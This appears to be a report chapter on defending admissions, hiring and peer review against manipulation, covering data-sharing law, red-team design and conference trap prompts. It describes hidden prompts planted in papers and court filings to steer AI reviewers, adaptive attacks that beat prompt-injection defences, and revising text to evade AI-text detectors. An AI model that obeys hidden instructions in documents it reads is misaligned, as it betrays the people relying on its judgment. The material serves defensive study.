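### Privacy and legal limits on pooling

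Most people in a shared database will have done nothing wrong. The US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act generally requires a student's consent before a college discloses education records. One exception lets a college disclose them to another college where the student wants to enrol, but this suits a question about one applicant better than a database of everyone.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but it limits the data to what the purpose requires and restricts important decisions made by software alone. In the United States, a company that compiles information on applicants for use in hiring may count as a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people the right to see and dispute what the agency holds about them.

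Institutions can reduce the risk by sharing less. For example, colleges could convert phone and bank account numbers into codes and compare only the codes. They would need a secret key, because without one a computer could quickly encode all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers and find a match. Essay fingerprints also need protection, since a fingerprint that captures meaning may reveal what the applicant wrote about.

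Khilar warns that pooling everyone's queries can itself leak information. If a shared system reports that it has seen an applicant before, it reveals that the person applied elsewhere. A fraudster with access could use the same answer to check whether a stolen identity was still safe to use. Letting members ask only about applications they have received would limit both problems.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one college wrongly flags an honest student and nine others act on the flag, the student loses ten chances instead of one. Colleges can reduce this risk by sharing the evidence instead of the verdict, for example that three applicants gave the same bank account. Staff at each college could then check whether the three are siblings with a joint account.

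## Red-team exercises and institutional responses

Before a college shares evidence with others, it should know how often its own gatekeeper is wrong. It can't fully determine this from its ordinary records, because nobody knows which past applications contained manipulation that staff missed. A red-team exercise, an authorised attempt to defeat one's own system to find weaknesses, avoids this problem because the testers know what they changed.

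### Designing the exercise

To test its résumé screener, an employer can have testers invent applicants, manipulate some of the résumés and submit them all by the normal route. The testers need permission from whoever is responsible for hiring and usually from the software vendor. Someone outside the screening team keeps a list of the fake applicants and withdraws them before a recruiter contacts anyone. If the employer shortlists the top fifty, even one fake applicant can push a real one out, so a test of ranking should run on a copy of the system with old applications.

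Each manipulated résumé needs a clean copy that is otherwise identical. Without one, testers can't tell whether an invented applicant advanced because of hidden text or because the invented career was strong. If they re-save the file to insert the text, they should re-save the clean copy with the same program, since re-saving alone can change what the screener extracts.

Testers also have to run each version several times, because a model can give the same submission different scores. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of conference papers. GPT-6-Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers.

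Suppose the score for an unchanged résumé varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a hidden list of skills adds 3 points on average. If the testers run each version once, the manipulated résumé scores lower than the clean one about a quarter of the time. If they run each version ten times and compare the averages, this happens about 1% of the time. The testers also need many different résumés, because repeated runs don't make one résumé representative.

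The exercise should measure both missed manipulation and wrongly flagged honest work. The most useful measure of missed manipulation is the share of manipulated submissions that pass the cutoff when their clean copies fail. To measure wrongful flags, testers can start with the clean copies, but invented files tend to be tidier than real ones. They should add honest files that look suspicious, such as scans with a searchable text layer, applications from siblings and essays by people writing in a second language. They need many honest files, because a detector that flags none of 100 could still have a false-positive rate as high as 3%. If 1% of applicants were manipulators, that rate would mean about three wrongly flagged applicants for every manipulator in the pool.

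### A test with real consequences

A NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, ran a test of this kind in 2026. Its rules required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for small changes such as copy-editing. Before enforcing these rules, NeurIPS (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector that divides a paper into passages and reports the share it classifies as AI-generated.

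None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, had half or more of its text flagged. The chairs then had ChatGPT write ten papers and tried a stricter setting with shorter passages. All ten scored at least 70%, but a 90% threshold would have missed three of them. Ten papers give only a rough estimate of recall.

The chairs rejected 178 of 969 submissions (18.4%) without a normal right of appeal. For another 123, they asked for earlier drafts as proof that the content was the authors' own. Finding no false alarms in 159 papers is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.9%, or 18 honest papers among 969. The true number is probably much lower, because the chairs used stricter settings for enforcement and cite audits that put the rate below 0.1%.

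The appeal rules had a weakness, because they normally excluded some of the people with the best defence against a false accusation. The chairs rejected 22 papers that scored 50% or more because the authors had denied using AI or had not declared any use. An author who truthfully denied using AI and got a mistaken score of 55% normally couldn't appeal, while one who admitted some use and scored 85% could.

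### Why a passed test proves little

The chairs did not test what happens when authors keep revising a paper until Pangram no longer flags it. Because the chairs named the detector and published the thresholds, anyone who submits next year can do this before submitting.

In any setting, a fixed test can overstate how well a gatekeeper will catch an adversary who adapts. If a gatekeeper catches 19 of 20 known methods and each is equally common, its recall is 95%. An adversary who finds the twentieth method will use it every time, and recall against that adversary will be zero.

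In October 2025, a team that included Nicholas Carlini published attacks on 12 defences against prompt injection and related tricks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

Testers should be free to change their methods between rounds. They should get the same feedback and number of attempts as a real submitter, and be able to rehearse on public models, as applicants can. After each round, the institution fixes what it can and the testers try again. The number of attempts and the time testers need for their first success are more informative than the share of a fixed list of attacks that the gatekeeper catches.

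A fixed list is still useful for checking that a software update hasn't reopened an old weakness. The institution should restrict access to the list and the testers' notes, because together they are a guide to beating its gatekeeper.

### What to record about an incident

Incident records show what adversaries actually did, whereas red-team exercises test what they could do. Most institutions record only the method and the damage, which isn't enough to tell whether attacks are escalating. The table shows what a fuller record of Lane Community College's first wave of fake applications might contain.

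| What to record | Lane's first wave |
|---|---|
| First sighting | A weekend in autumn 2022 |
| Method | About 1,000 applications, hundreds with similar contact details |
| What the college changed | Disabled the email addresses and asked for more proof of identity |
| Next method | Ghost students in courses with no prerequisites, by summer 2023 |
| Delay | Roughly nine months |
| Evidence that the same people were responsible | None published |

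When staff first spot a new method, they should record both when the submission arrived and when they discovered it. Institutions that keep the original files can also search them for earlier examples. If a method that seemed to be a response to a change by the college appears in files from before that change, the change didn't cause it. Staff should also record what feedback the submitter received and how many submissions arrived in the same period, so they can later tell whether the method is becoming more common or total submissions are just rising.

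### What public records miss

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, records harm involving AI systems. It relies mainly on news reports that volunteers and the public submit. MITRE, a US research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI, illustrated with case studies.

Some ATLAS cases resemble those in hiring and admissions. One describes a person who got past the identity service ID.me, which California's colleges also use, and collected at least $3.4 million through false unemployment claims. In another, researchers built a copy of an email filter from the scores it left in messages, then practised on the copy. That case is a good reason not to return exact scores to submitters.

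ATLAS breaks each case into steps, which makes it a better model for recording escalation than a collection of news stories. But its case studies usually cover one operation, and some describe researchers' exercises instead of crimes. Neither collection systematically follows an adversary from one blocked method to the next. The number of entries in either is also weak evidence of how common an attack is.

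Many cases never become public. An institution may fear embarrassment or a lawsuit, or may not want to reveal how it caught someone. Courts are more open. *AI Prompt Injections*, by the US law firm Mintz, describes how a court in Brazil fined two lawyers for hiding instructions to the court's AI in a petition.

Other cases come to light by chance. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar in Sweden, found a hidden prompt in a figure in a preprint while searching for such prompts out of curiosity. The journal version omits the prompt, so a search of published papers would have missed it. Another paper was published with its hidden prompt, and the publisher has since retracted it.

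Institutions can share some information privately. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference collects the names of people who break its ethics rules and may give them to other conferences or journals on request. This helps identify repeat offenders, but recipients of a list of names get ICML's verdict without the evidence behind it.

### How ICML's trap worked

ICML's best-known cases involve reviewers rather than authors. For its 2026 conference, ICML planted hidden instructions, called trap prompts, to reveal forbidden AI use.

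ICML had two policies for reviewers. The conservative one banned LLMs, while the permissive one allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews but not for judging the work. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* explains that about 70% of the people the conference surveyed were likely to use an LLM for polishing. Because the permissive policy allowed polishing, ICML could no longer use some detectors of AI-written text to enforce the rules. According to Agarwal and colleagues, who include the conference's programme chairs, nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to review under the conservative one.

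ICML picked two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF for any LLM to include both in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the file to an LLM and pasted the result into the review form would probably submit both phrases without noticing. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the instruction.

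The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Its main advantage is that the organisers choose the phrases at random, so the risk of a false accusation doesn't depend on a reviewer's style. A detector that looks for typical AI wording may accuse the same person repeatedly because they write that way. ICML calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. If people had written all of those reviews, an ordinary detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 53.

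The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed the 51 reviewers who had used LLMs in more than half of their reviews, and deleted their remaining reviews.

The penalty extended to papers because ICML requires each paper to nominate a qualified "reciprocal reviewer", normally one of its authors, in return for the reviews it receives. If reciprocal reviewers broke the ban while reviewing other people's work, ICML rejected the papers that had nominated them. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of violations by 398 reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 reviewers who broke the ban were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so their violations led to no rejections.

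This gives authors a reason to choose a conscientious colleague. It also punishes co-authors who did nothing wrong and may not have known about the breach. The rejections were unrelated to the papers' quality.

### How many reviewers escaped

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap was easy to avoid and was publicly known for almost the entire review period. It probably caught mainly reviewers who pasted in an AI's review without reading it closely.

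Later evidence suggests that most violations went undetected. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey conducted after the review process ended. Of 732 reviewers who said they were under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. The survey excluded anyone already caught, so these were additional cases. If the respondents were typical, about 2,400 reviewers broke the ban without being detected, and the trap caught roughly one in six violators.

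That is a rough estimate, since only about 7% of reviewers took part and some may have hidden their AI use even in an anonymous survey. The trap also wasn't designed to catch every kind of AI use that reviewers admitted. Someone who used an LLM to polish a few sentences without uploading the paper broke the ban but never exposed the LLM to the hidden instruction.

The trap relies on models following hidden commands, the same weakness that lets a dishonest author manipulate an AI reviewer, so it may become less effective as models improve. It worked more than 80% of the time with most of the models ICML tried before the deadline, but some survey respondents already called the method obsolete.

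The survey accompanied a randomised experiment on the ban. The ban seemed to change reviewers' behaviour, as Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written when reviewers had been randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. But this had almost no measurable effect on scores or decisions. Among papers whose authors were open to either policy, ICML accepted 27.0% of those randomly assigned to the ban and 26.5% of the rest. A conference may still want a ban to protect confidential manuscripts, a benefit the experiment didn't test.

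### Objections at NeurIPS

NeurIPS used trap prompts later in 2026. Its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) barred reviewers from using an LLM on any paper unless the conference had specifically allowed it, and even then they could use only the LLM the conference supplied.

The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers complained on social media. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, argued that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship peer review depends on. Auer had found the hidden text after converting a PDF to Word, and initially rejected the paper because its authors seemed to have planted the text. He realized his mistake after finding similar text in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit.

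Reviewers who look for manipulation, as they should, may penalise innocent authors for prompts the organisers hid, which is a more serious practical problem than hurt feelings. NeurIPS said it was telling reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise individual papers, but it could only correct those who got in touch. A conference could avoid the problem by telling all reviewers to report hidden text without lowering a paper's score.

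Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in her own. She called the method a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort and helped develop the method, said researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated reviews. That support may come mostly from authors, who benefit when reviewers take more care.

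The false-alarm rate also depends on the choice of phrases. The Transmitter gives an example from NeurIPS, "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. If the conference relied on common phrases like this, ICML's very low false-alarm rate would not apply to it. The organisers said they couldn't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

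Both conferences also considered ways to make violations less tempting. Many people in the ICML survey blamed their workload, and some wanted conferences to provide an approved LLM that records how reviewers use it. NeurIPS began testing its own tool. It randomly assigned each participating reviewer's papers to no AI help, open-ended help or more structured guidance.

### What each response teaches and costs

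Any response to manipulation gives the adversary some information and imposes some cost on honest people. The table compares the main options.

| Response | What an adversary can learn | Cost to honest people |
|---|---|---|
| Strip hidden text without comment | Very little, except that the trick doesn't seem to help | Small, if the software keeps text that screen readers need |
| Delay the answer | The same as before, but later | Everyone waits |
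| Give less detail | Less from each attempt | Harder to correct a real mistake |
| Add human review | How a second reader judges | Slower decisions |
| Check identity | Which identities and documents pass | Excludes some people without standard documents |
| Penalise | That the institution detected the method | Severe if the accusation is wrong |
| Judge something other than the document | Which skills or facts they would need | Time, travel or stress |

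Adversaries learn less when defenders strip hidden text than when they penalise it. If an employer removes a hidden list of skills and scores the rest normally, the applicant gets an ordinary decision and may keep wasting effort on the trick. A penalty can deter others, but it also shows the person caught that their method is detectable. The Blog of the APA (2025) interviewed an author who had hidden a self-serving prompt in a paper. In hindsight, the author would have preferred a prompt that didn't ask for praise, since it "might not risk rejection". That lesson was fairly harmless, but a fraud ring could learn from a penalty in the same way.

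Stripping hidden text also does nothing to stop visible persuasion. When an AI reviewer had originally recommended rejection, Li, Zhang and colleagues succeeded more than half the time by rewording the abstract. NeurIPS's handbook calls text tuned to please an AI a grey zone and only warns reviewers to expect it.

If an advertising platform released its decisions on new accounts only once a day, the seven halving steps would take a week instead of a couple of hours. The platform could exempt established advertisers, so most honest customers would notice no difference. Delay achieves little against a ring that sends a thousand applications at once.

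Mintz calls meaningful human review "the single most important safeguard" for employers. ICML's experience suggests that this depends on people doing the review themselves, because many of its human reviewers used AI even after agreeing not to. If a recruiter checking an AI's decision pastes the résumé into a chatbot, the chatbot may have the same weakness as the first AI. An institution that relies on human review has to give its reviewers enough time to do it.

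Penalties work best against people with a reputation to lose. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, treats a hidden request for a good review as attempted collusion. If the request works, ICLR holds responsible both the author and the reviewer who used the LLM. ICML can reject all of an author's papers over one prompt injection, even if some co-authors didn't know about it. A penalty this broad needs strong evidence and a real chance to appeal.

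Judging applicants on something other than a document is usually the most expensive option, but it leaves the least room for tricks with text. An employer could give finalists a short task and ask them to explain their choices. Applicants who prepare by learning the job become better candidates. A live task can disadvantage disabled or nervous applicants, so the employer should offer adjustments and keep the task close to the actual work.

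### Secrecy and the right to reasons

Giving less detail about decisions slows probing, but honest applicants need to know the reasons for a decision so they can correct errors or challenge discrimination. How much an institution may withhold depends on where it is and what it decides.

In the United States, employers generally don't have to explain why they rejected someone. But under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that plans to reject an applicant because of a background report from an outside company must first give the applicant a copy of the report. Federal law also lets students see their education records, but this right doesn't cover applicants who never attend the college.

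US lenders must give the main specific reasons for refusing credit. They can't just say that the applicant's score was too low, but they don't have to reveal the scoring formula. The rule doesn't apply to hiring or admissions, though it shows that an institution can give useful reasons while keeping its exact thresholds private.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes further, giving people a right to meaningful information about the logic of important decisions made by software alone. In December 2023, the EU's top court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. For the same reason, the regulation could cover an AI gatekeeper that officially only advises. In February 2025, the court added that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.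 A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Some laws that require institutions to explain their decisions make an exception for fraud. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why they removed a post and whether they used automation, but not if the post is deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover hiring and education. They let a business leave out details that would weaken its defences against fraud. Under both exceptions, an honest person whom the institution mistakes for a fraudster may receive the least explanation.

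Institutions can reduce the conflict between explaining a rejection and helping adversaries by giving reasons that applicants can answer with evidence. A prober who reads "Your application scored 68 and the cutoff is 70" learns exactly how far to go, while an honest applicant learns nothing they can correct. If the reason is instead "We could not confirm that you worked for this employer from 2019 to 2022", an honest applicant can send a payslip or correct a date. A fraudster learns which claim failed but still has to produce evidence that the employer will confirm.
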